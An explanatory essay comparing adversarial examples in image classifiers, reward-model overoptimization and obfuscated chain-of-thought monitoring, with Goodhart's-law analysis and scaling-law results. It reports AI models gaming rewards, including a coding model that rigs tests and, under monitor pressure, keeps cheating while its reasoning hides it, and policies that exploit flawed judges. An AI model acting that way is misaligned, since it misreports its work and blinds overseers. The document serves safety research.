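# Whether adversarial examples, reward-model overoptimization and monitor obfuscation are one phenomenon

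## Three failures and the claim that they are one

Broadly defined, a detector is any system whose scores or labels people or other programs rely on. Examples include a spam filter, a network that sorts photographs by what they show, a model that grades a chatbot's answers during training, and a model that checks another model's reasoning for signs of cheating. Each detector's output stands in for its true target, which is something its builders care about but cannot check by hand every time, such as the real class of an image, the real quality of an answer, or whether a model cheated.

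A detector can be right in almost every ordinary case and still become useless once something searches for inputs that it judges favourably. Researchers had recorded this failure in image classifiers by 2013 (adversarial examples), in the reward models used to shape language models by 2020 (overoptimization), and in the monitoring of reasoning models by 2025 (obfuscation). Several researchers have suggested that the three are closely related, or even the same failure. If so, people who build monitors should be able to learn a good deal about what to expect from more than a decade of work on images, though the analogy could mislead them if it holds only loosely.

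### An image with the wrong label

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues started with pictures that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled correctly. They then changed the pixels by amounts the eye can hardly detect. The paper prints a random sample of the altered pictures, and AlexNet labelled every one of them "ostrich".

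The researchers found these pictures by search. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r such that the classifier assigns l to x + r, with every pixel still in its legal range. Finding the exact minimum is hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they used a standard numerical optimizer to minimize a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classifier's loss for l. They tuned the weight to get the smallest change that still made the classifier assign l. They called the results adversarial examples, meaning inputs found by search that a detector misjudges although a careful human would judge them correctly. The only adversary in these experiments was the optimizer, which the researchers ran themselves.

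Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single step. Their method finds the direction of change that raises the classifier's error for each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same tiny amount in its direction. In one demonstration, that amount matched the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record. Theorists still study this weakness. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates it with two pictures of a panda that look identical to a human, but the network names only one correctly.

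### A summary that scores higher and reads worse

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to write good short summaries of Reddit posts. Nobody has a formula for a good summary, so they used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a three-step method in which a learned model judges the summaries instead.

1. Hired labelers read a post and two candidate summaries and pick the better one. The researchers gathered over 64,000 such comparisons.
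2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. Given a post and a summary it returns a single number. Its training minimizes the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_other), where σ is the logistic function, so the gap between two scores becomes an estimate of the log odds that a labeler would pick the one summary over the other.
3. The language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring summaries become likelier. Researchers call the model in training the policy, since it amounts to a rule for producing outputs.

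This works very well in moderation. Labelers preferred a fairly small policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate examples.

The trouble comes with more of the same. The researchers trained a range of policies against an early version of the reward model, and varied the optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training selects for the score. They did this through a penalty on drift. A policy's full reward for a summary y of a post x was

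R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting policy. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence, a measure, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), of how far a policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began and a small β lets it wander. Under light pressure the summaries improved. Under more, the labelers' preferences fell behind what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became "anti-correlated with human preferences": a higher score meant a worse summary.

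One of the posts came from a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics. The overoptimized policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended in a profane plea for a change of policy. Its summary of another post, about a worker who watched Netflix all day, had the same misspelled "postponees" and almost the same plea. The detector's error is structured, meaning it follows a pattern that a search can find and repeat.

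Overoptimization means raising a learned score past the point where the true target stops improving and begins to fall. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated instead of doing the task. This can also happen when humans are the judges. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a policy that learned to hold a robotic claw between the camera and a ball, so that human supervisors thought it had grasped the ball. Newer reward models still have the problem. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs, each with a good answer and a hacked one, and reports severe failures on particular kinds of hack across eight reward models.

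### Cheating that drops out of the reasoning

A reasoning model writes text, called its chain of thought, before it acts or answers. The chain of thought is largely in ordinary language, so a person or another model can read it. A monitor is a detector that reads a model's reasoning, outputs or internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) to flag misbehaviour.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a coding model whose task was to make a set of software tests pass. Sometimes it rigged the tests instead of fixing the program, and it often wrote the plan explicitly in its chain of thought, where a monitor could easily detect it. When the researchers reduced its reward for reasoning that set off the monitor, the model still cheated, though less often, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one printed example, the reasoning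 discusses possible bugs in the program, but the edit that follows replaces a test's check with an instruction that does nothing.

Obfuscation is a trained change after which misbehaviour continues but the monitored signal no longer shows it. The model need not intend to conceal anything. The monitor's owners lose monitorability, which *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains as whether a monitor can use the chain of thought to tell if a model is taking dangerous actions. Monitorability differs from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. The subtitle of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, includes the word "fragile".

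### What "one phenomenon" could mean

Someone who calls these one phenomenon could be making any of three claims, some much stronger than others.

The weakest is a claim about form: in each case something maximizes an imperfect score. The three do line up this way.

| Failure | Detector | True target | What the search changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Image classifier | Real class of the image | The pixels |
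| Overoptimization | Reward model | Real quality of the answer | The policy, and so its answers |
| Obfuscation | Monitor of the chain of thought | Whether the model cheated | The policy, and so its reasoning |

But many things fit this pattern. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. It proves that, across all possible policies (including randomized ones), two reward functions can be related this way only if one of them is constant, giving the same reward whatever happens. Practically any imperfect score can therefore fail in this way, so finding the pattern in three places is unsurprising.

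A stronger claim is that the same property of detectors causes all three failures. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested a candidate for that property when they compared image classifiers to a Potemkin village, because the classifiers work well on natural data but fail outside it. If reward models and monitors fail in the same way and for the same reason, the three failures share a cause.

Another claim, and the one that matters most to people building systems, is that predictions and defences carry over from one failure to the others. Adaptive evaluation is a good test case. It means testing a detector against an optimizer set up to defeat it, rather than on a fixed test set. If this practice carries over from images, good results on a fixed collection of transcripts are only weak evidence that a monitor works.

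The form can be present without either of the other two. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) retells the story of a governor of Delhi who offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to collect it. The bounty hunters maximized an imperfect score, and the true target, fewer cobras, suffered. But every carcass was a dead cobra, so the clerk who counted them made no mistake that a sharper clerk would have avoided, whereas AlexNet's "ostrich" label was wrong. The remedies also differ, because the governor needed to pay for something else, and training the clerk on difficult carcasses would have changed nothing.

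Suppose, as another example, that a test score equals ability plus luck, and an employer hires the top scorer out of a thousand candidates. The new hire will probably disappoint, because part of the lead was luck. But if ability and luck are both normally distributed, a higher score still points to higher expected ability, however many candidates the employer tests. Expected ability rises more slowly than the score, but it never turns down as the curve for the Reddit summaries did. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization with a large reward model in place of human labelers. They derive this result formally and conclude that noise of this kind cannot explain the fall they observed.

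Two failures can also share a remedy without sharing a cause. Stopping the search early would have kept the Reddit summaries from getting worse, and capping the bounty would have limited the breeding of cobras. Limits like these work under many different causes, so their helping with two failures is only weak evidence that the failures share a cause.

### Who has connected them

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* linked adversarial examples to reward models as early as 2016. It observed that a sophisticated reward function may have to refer to abstract concepts, that a neural network may have to learn those concepts, and that neural networks can be vulnerable to adversarial counterexamples. On this account, a reward model can be vulnerable because it is a neural network. Hendrycks and colleagues went further, writing that an agent tasked with maximizing a learned measure of utility would have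 an incentive to "find and exploit any errors in the learned utility proxy, similar to adversarial examples". They concluded that developers should make learned reward functions adversarially robust and test them regularly for loopholes. Gao and colleagues, who studied reward-model overoptimization, call adversarial attacks and robustness "very closely related fields" but don't claim that the phenomena are the same.

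Others have since acted on the connection. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to generate adversarial inputs for reward models, adds them to the training data, and reports that the resulting models are harder to hack. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) treats reward hacking as a worst-case problem in which a policy has to do well even when an adversary chooses the reward. Goodfellow and colleagues had described adversarial training for images similarly, as minimizing the worst-case error when an adversary alters the images.

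Researchers were slower to connect monitoring with the other two failures. In their 2021 roadmap, Hendrycks and colleagues warned that capable models might become skilled at obscuring deception from monitors, but they put this warning under "monitoring", adversarial examples under "robustness" and the gaming of learned objectives under "alignment". They compared covert behaviour to Volkswagen's evasion of emissions tests and to digital organisms that evolved to play dead under observation, not to adversarial images. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, came closer to a single account by treating reward models, other overseers and auditing tools all as helpers that the main model may exploit. The research also shares some authors, including Wojciech Zaremba, who coauthored both the 2013 paper on image classifiers and OpenAI's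 2025 work on monitoring.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies flaws in the reward as a source of lost monitorability separate from training against a monitor. It also lists other possible sources: the chain of thought may leak into the grading by accident, the model may reason without writing text, or training on the answers may affect the reasoning because one model writes both. If a chain of thought can stop being informative although nobody has optimized against the monitor, then some losses of monitorability do not share even the abstract form, at least with the monitor as the imperfect score. The claim that the three failures are one is most plausible for the narrower case in which a monitor's verdict is used in training.

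### Three proposed differences

Even in that narrower case, there are three places where the analogy may break.

- Who optimizes. An adversarial image usually comes from somebody outside the system who runs a search against a finished classifier. With reward models and monitors, the developer's own training process does the searching; as *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) puts it, "The training signal itself acts as the adversary." The freedom of the search may differ too. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that an agent cannot necessarily feed a reward model any input it likes and has to bring about the right observations in its environment. That restriction looks weaker for a language model, which writes the very text that the reward model reads.
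- What is detected. The altered panda is still recognizably a panda, and labelers could see that the gymnastics summary was bad. In both cases the evidence is in front of the detector and the detector gets it wrong. A chain of thought after obfuscation may hold no sign of the cheating, in which case a perfect reader of that text would miss it as well.
- How able the optimizer is. The one-step attack on image classifiers uses nothing but the direction in which the error grows. Gao and colleagues thought the language models in their experiments "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies" and warned that their measured trends might break down for models that are. A model that can reason about how people will check its work is potentially a different sort of optimizer, and regularities measured on the weaker sort may not extend to it.

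## What happens when an imperfect score is optimized

Take any candidate that a detector can score, such as an image, an answer or a summary, and write its score as

M = G + ξ

where G is the candidate's value on the true target and ξ is the detector's error. The equation assumes nothing, because ξ is just whatever remains after subtracting G from M. Over ordinary candidates the errors may well average zero, and a builder who tests the detector on a random sample will be satisfied with it. But an optimizer doesn't pick at random. It picks the candidate with the highest M, and a candidate can come out on top because G is high, because ξ is high, or because of some of each.

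### Why the winner's error is large

Suppose that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero. Among candidates that score m, the average true value is then

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

and the rest of m is error. If the variance of G is 4 and the variance of the error is 1, candidates with a score of 5 have an average true value of 4 and an average error of 1. At a score of 10 the split is 8 and 2. The error averaged zero over all the candidates, so the selection alone produced it. Gao and colleagues interpret the formula as a division of the search effort between the goal and the noise, in proportion to their variances.

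More searching raises the score, but slowly. The best of 100 normal draws lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. For large n the distance grows like √(2 log n). The winner's true value and its error both grow at that rate, so in this model, as in the earlier example of the employer, more searching does not lower the winner's true value on average. The Reddit summaries did get worse, so some assumption of the model must be wrong. Either the error has a different distribution, or it depends on which candidates the search reaches.

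The most important feature of the error's distribution is its tail, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. When the error is normally distributed, a huge score usually belongs to a candidate with a good deal of both merit and luck, whereas under a power law, extreme errors are much more common and a huge score usually belongs to an unremarkable candidate with one of them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed error has only a weak effect, but that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G become negatively correlated among the top scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a related result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) for policies trained with a KL penalty. If the error is light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true value, but if it is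 heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores with no more true value than the model they started from.

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, so heavy tails don't seem to explain the fall with these models. They warn that future sources of reward may be different.

The other possibility is that the error depends on the region searched. Suppose that longer answers were better throughout a reward model's training data, so the model learned to score them higher. If that pattern holds only up to 300 words, each extra word beyond that raises the score and lowers the quality. A search that keeps lengthening its answers then makes them worse, even without rare, large errors in the score.

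In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) allowed the error to depend on the goal and found that when both have light tails, the dependence does not change the nature of the effect. This is consistent with the example of long answers, because results about tails concern ever larger scores. If an error can never exceed 10 points, a score of 1,000 guarantees a true value of at least 990, whatever the error depends on. A search that can only reach scores of about 12 has no such guarantee, and the true value of what it finds could drop from 6 to 2 over the last part of the range.

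### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant argued that people were using the phrase for several different failures, and distinguished four of them.

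In the regressional variant, selecting for a high score on a noisy measure also selects for noise, as in the derivation above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Taller people play better on average, but the tallest people available will not be the best players. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental variant because it affects any inexact measure.

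In the extremal variant, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a rule that links its readings to storm damage fails for the strongest storms. A learned approximation can fail in a similar way, as when a straight line fitted to the flat part of a curve is extended past that part. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation, and considers the extremal one harder to anticipate because weak optimization may not reveal it.

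The causal variant occurs when someone acts on a measure instead of using it to select. A teacher who alters students' grades raises the grades without anyone learning more. A university that admits students with high grades avoids this problem, although noise in the grades still affects its choices. An intervention can also break a relationship that people had understood correctly. For example, a company that builds many windmills where the wind is strong will slow the wind there.

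The adversarial variant needs another agent with its own goals. In the standard example, the cobra breeders, the authorities created the incentive themselves. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from cases where the agent already had a different goal and exploits what it knows about the measure. They connect those cases to Campbell's law, the principle that a social indicator attracts more corruption the more people use it to make decisions.

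These variants can overlap. An adversary works by bringing about one of the other three, so "adversarial" describes who causes the failure, while "regressional", "extremal" and "causal" describe how it happens. An altered photograph is plausibly an extremal failure, since natural photographs don't contain such patterns, and it is also adversarial if an attacker made it. The overoptimized summaries look like a mixture of regressional and extremal failure. Obfuscation resembles the altered grades, because training changes the text that the monitor reads while the cheating continues. If this classification is right, the three failures don't all belong to the same variant, which is some evidence against treating them as one phenomenon.

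### Measuring the rise and the fall

Until 2022, researchers had often seen overoptimization but had not measured it carefully, because every measurement required more human judgments. Gao and colleagues replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its score as the true target G.

1. A policy writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labels the answer it scores higher as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers held back a tenth for testing.
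2. Smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learn to predict those labels.
3. The researchers optimize a policy's answers against one of the proxies, and have the gold model score the results along the way.

The experiments used two optimization methods, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The policy doesn't change, and the KL divergence of the selected answers from ordinary ones is log n − (n − 1)/n, which depends only on n. Reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step.

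Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score over the starting policy, they found that these formulas fit:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Both formulas describe a curve that rises and then falls. The coefficient α sets how fast the curve rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down. The researchers chose the formulas empirically, trying several and keeping the ones that fit. They note that the one for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

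With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers compared (n) | True gain R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 148 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

With these numbers, choosing from 22,000 answers works no better than choosing from six, although the proxy gives the winner of the larger search a much higher score. The formula for reinforcement learning has a logarithm, which grows more slowly, so with the same α and β its curve would not peak until d is about 20, or a KL divergence of 400 nats. The real coefficients differ between the two methods, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way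 to compare how much optimization two different methods apply.

The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it correctly predicted later results. The researchers chose it when they had seen results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Individual answers vary less smoothly than the averages. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten candidates, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among a hundred, the top answer was a muddled one about a tornado. The top answer's proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while its gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model is therefore an imperfect judge of riddles too. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs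 from the gold model, but not any further gap between the gold model and what people want. The researchers acknowledge this as the main limitation of their work.

They attribute the shortfall that appears even in the early slope to regressional error, and most of β to extremal error, which arises as the answers leave the range on which the proxy was trained. Larger proxies had smaller β, while α in reinforcement learning hardly changed with proxy size. The smaller β fits this interpretation, since a larger reward model could plausibly be more reliable on unfamiliar answers, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation separately. They expected no adversarial error from policies as weak as theirs.

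The size of the policy had little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold score was almost the same for both, whether the proxy had 12 million parameters or 3 billion. The researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize considerably sooner. They tested only these two sizes, and the larger was only five times the size of the smaller.

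The KL penalty was also less useful than its popularity suggests. With the penalty, a policy reached a higher proxy score at any given KL divergence, but the gold score depended only on the divergence. The penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, so its effect was similar to stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

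### What later work has changed

Researchers have since found the rise and fall in other settings. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it again for ordinary best-of-n sampling. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that direct preference optimization (DPO) degrades similarly at high KL divergence, even though it trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

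Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) explain the early rise mathematically in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treat optimization as choosing one response from a collection whose true values are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. The starting policy chooses independently of those values. If the optimized policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K nats, a standard inequality from information theory bounds the expected gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The smallest value of this bound is σ√(2K), so the expected gain can't grow faster than the square root of the KL divergence.

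The same paper also examines the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. Aouad and colleagues proved that the gain is also limited to roughly σ√(2 log M), where M is now the number of comparisons. Optimizing beyond log M nats therefore brings no further benefit, and a tenfold increase in data raises that limit by only 2.3 nats. They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, but log M accounted for 99.0%. The data are therefore much stronger evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M than for the exact form. The fits also cover only the height of the peak, not the fall after it.

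Results on policy size have become more mixed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak model checks medical answers against a list of criteria. Policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters won credit that a panel of reference judges rejected, and the share of such credit grew at a comparable rate in all three. This agrees with the 2022 result over a similar range. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one case in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter model under methods like DPO. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though no model closed the gap.

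*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that the effect of optimization depends on the kind of judge. Policies were trained to write stories, with language models as judges. In each round a policy wrote two stories for a prompt, a judge picked the better one, and training moved the policy towards it. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned in text first. A 32-billion-parameter model served as the gold standard. With a verdict-only judge, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. With a reasoning judge, the gold rating peaked at about step 130 for the policy with 8 billion parameters, at about step 320 for the one with 4 billion, and near the end of training, which lasted about 460 steps, for the two smaller ones.

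Gao and colleagues expected this pattern and did not find it, but the two results don't directly contradict each other. Gao and colleagues located the peaks by KL divergence, while Raychev and colleagues located them by training step. A larger policy might peak at an earlier step just because it moves further with each one.

The story-writing experiment also casts doubt on a suggestion Gao and colleagues made in 2022, on weak evidence, that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization. Reasoning judges were more accurate than verdict-only judges on held-out comparisons at every size, but the policies they trained had lower peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. Even within a single training run, a judge that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than its later version at 82.3%. However, the gold model was itself a verdict-only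 judge from the same model family, so it may have favoured policies trained by verdict-only judges. A different judge preferred the stories from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to settle the matter.

Sometimes true quality does not rise at all. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two small policies on school mathematics problems, rewarding solutions that a judge accepted without access to the correct answer. Under one judge, the share of held-out solutions accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Under another, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% and correctness fell to 2%. One accepted solution set out every step properly but gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. Average accuracy rose by no more than four percentage points in any of the twelve combinations of policy and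 judge.

Wang also ran a control in which the reward came from the correct answers. The larger policy then gained 5.4 points, so the judge was probably the reason it hadn't improved under the judge's reward. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even with the correct answers, so its flat start may be due more to the training recipe.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) allows for results of this kind. Under its assumptions, as selection gets stronger, the true reward can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The curve from 2022 is one of these four, and knowing that a score is imperfect isn't enough to predict which one will occur.

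### Images and monitors on the same axes

For an image classifier, the natural measure of optimization pressure is how much an attacker may alter the image. Error under the best possible attack can only grow as this limit rises, because every alteration allowed under a smaller limit is still allowed. Accuracy therefore falls from the start, with no early rise. The curve ends where alterations become large enough to turn a panda into a picture of something else, because the classifier is then right to change its label.

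The early rise is missing because the attacker begins with a picture that the classifier already labels correctly and looks for a wrong label, so the search can't improve on its starting point. A developer who optimizes against a reward model begins with mediocre answers and wants better ones, and for a while raising the reward model's score does improve them. An image search would be more similar if it started from random pixels and tried to draw an ostrich by maximizing the classifier's score for "ostrich". Its early steps might well make the picture more like an ostrich. So the curves may differ only because people have searched classifiers and reward models for different purposes, and the difference doesn't show that the two have different kinds of flaw.

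Monitors are closer to reward models in this respect, since the penalty in OpenAI's experiment reduced the cheating somewhat. But the three curves are unlikely to match numerically. KL divergence did not provide a common scale for best-of-n and reinforcement learning even when both used the same proxies, and there is no obvious way to convert between nats and pixel changes.

### Whether the common form explains anything

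A sceptic can fairly object that this account is too general to be interesting. Gao and colleagues note that overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is performance on a finite set of examples and the goal is performance in general. Manheim and Garrabrant intend their categories to cover human institutions as well as algorithms. The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that any natural definition of Goodhart's law that includes the regressional variant is very broad, and that the "adversarial" category may be too broad to be very useful. If school examinations and overfitted regressions share the form M = G + ξ, we learn little about three kinds of detector by finding that they share it too.

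The work on the early rise strengthens this objection. The bound of σ√(2K) comes from a model that assumes only normal draws and a limit on how far the choice may depart from one made without seeing the scores. The model doesn't involve a neural network, so the bound would apply equally to a committee that picks grant proposals. Two detectors could therefore both produce the square-root rise and have nothing else in common.

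In the proofs by Aouad and colleagues, the ideal proxy scores each response by its expected true value given the comparisons. Optimizing that proxy beyond what the data support wastes effort but does no harm, so the gain levels off and never declines. If the gain does decline, the proxy is worse than it had to be given its data, and the search has reached responses where this is so. A decline therefore depends on the particular detector and search.

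Overfitting is also easier to distinguish from the three failures than the common form suggests. Testing on fresh examples of the same kind as the training data normally exposes an overfitted model. Such tests did not expose AlexNet's weakness, because it classified ordinary photographs well, and they ranked the judges of short stories in the wrong order. These detectors do well on new data as long as nobody has searched for data that fool them. The cobra bounty differs even more from the three failures, because its count was never wrong.

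So the objection succeeds against the weakest claim of unity, that each failure involves maximizing an imperfect score. It doesn't refute the claim that the detectors share a flaw, because that claim is about why β is greater than zero. The formulas can't settle whether they share one, since researchers fit α and β after the fact. A common cause would have to explain why a detector that is right almost everywhere has errors that a search can reach.

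## Why a search finds errors that random inputs miss

The leading candidate for a common cause is that learned detectors make structured errors, and a process that keeps raising the score is likely to find them. This section starts with image classifiers because researchers have spent the longest trying to explain their errors.

### Explanations for images

Szegedy and colleagues compared changes found by search with random ones on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still labeled about half of them correctly. Changes found by search, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, left the digits readable, but the classifier labeled none of them correctly.

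In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, yet one lies near almost every ordinary image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this explanation a year later and argued for a simpler one, that classifiers behave too much like linear functions of their many inputs.

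A linear detector multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and someone may change each input by 0.01 in either direction. If every change has the same sign as its weight, each one adds 0.0001 to the score, and the total is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. The standard deviation of the total is √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, so the score typically moves only a hundredth as far. With n inputs, weights of size m and changes of size ε, aligned changes move the score by εmn and random ones by about εm√n. A search that finds the aligned changes therefore moves the score about √n times as far as random changes do, and this factor is larger for images with more pixels, since each pixel is an input.

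To move the score by even 0.5, a random change needs three quarters of its signs to be right. The chance of that is less than one in 10⁵⁰⁰, so trying more random changes doesn't help in practice. Someone who can see only the score can instead change the inputs one at a time, note which changes help, and know every sign after 10,000 trials. Someone who can see the weights needs only one calculation, which is why a one-step attack can work.

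Whether a movement of 1.0 matters depends on how much the score varies among ordinary inputs. If the inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the score also has a standard deviation of 1, and changing each input by 1% of its standard deviation moves the score by a full standard deviation. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that ordinary differences can add up across inputs too. If two classes differ by 0.5 on every input, always in the direction of its weight, their scores differ by 50 and a movement of 1.0 is trivial. On their account, a classifier with many inputs is vulnerable only if it also gives weight to directions in which ordinary images hardly vary.

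Some of the evidence fits the linear explanation well. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a purely linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Aligned changes of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate to 99%. They also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near particular points and so doesn't extrapolate along straight lines. It misclassified 55% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a more linear network.

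Random inputs can also produce errors. Given images of pure noise, the more linear network assigned some digit a probability above one half in 98% of cases. The network had no label for "none of these", and pure noise is far from any digit, in a region where a nearly linear function tends to give extreme values. The contrast between search and chance therefore holds for small changes to ordinary images, but not for every kind of random input.

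### Errors that several classifiers share

A structured error could still be specific to one network. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained the same small network on each. They searched for changes that fooled one network, scaled them up to a standard deviation of 0.1, and showed the altered digits to the other. It misread 43% of them, compared with 2.7% of digits with random noise of the same size. Without the scaling, the figures were 5.9% and 2.4%. A network with a different design, trained on the same half as the first, misread 98% of the scaled-up examples. Researchers call this carryover of errors between networks transfer, and in this small experiment it depended heavily on shared training data.

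The linear explanation predicts some transfer. If the weights of two detectors in the worked example have the same sign for 70% of the inputs, a change aligned with the first detector's weights moves the second detector's score by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, 40 times the typical effect of a random change. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on similar data come to resemble the same linear classifier. When their deep network and a linear one both misread an altered digit, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network. The researchers acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain all the shared mistakes.

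It also left open why separately trained networks learn similar weights that look senseless to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these weights are useful. Let y be an image's class, written as +1 or −1, and let a feature f be any number computed from the image x. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst allowed small change to each image. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful improves a classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs but also makes the classifier easy to fool.

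They tested this with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

1. For each training photograph they picked a target label at random, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.
2. They searched for a slight alteration that made an ordinary classifier favour the target label.
3. They stored the altered photograph under the target label, so that to a person most labels in the new collection looked wrong.
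4. They trained a new network from scratch on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network classified about 63% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% for normal training. Almost all its evidence linking cats to the label "cat" had come from alterations that people can hardly see. In a stricter version, every image in a given class got the same wrong label, so anything a person could recognize was associated with the wrong label. Accuracy was still about 44%. Network designs that learned more from the relabelled photographs were also more vulnerable to transferred attacks, as one would expect if attacks transfer because many networks learn the same useful features.

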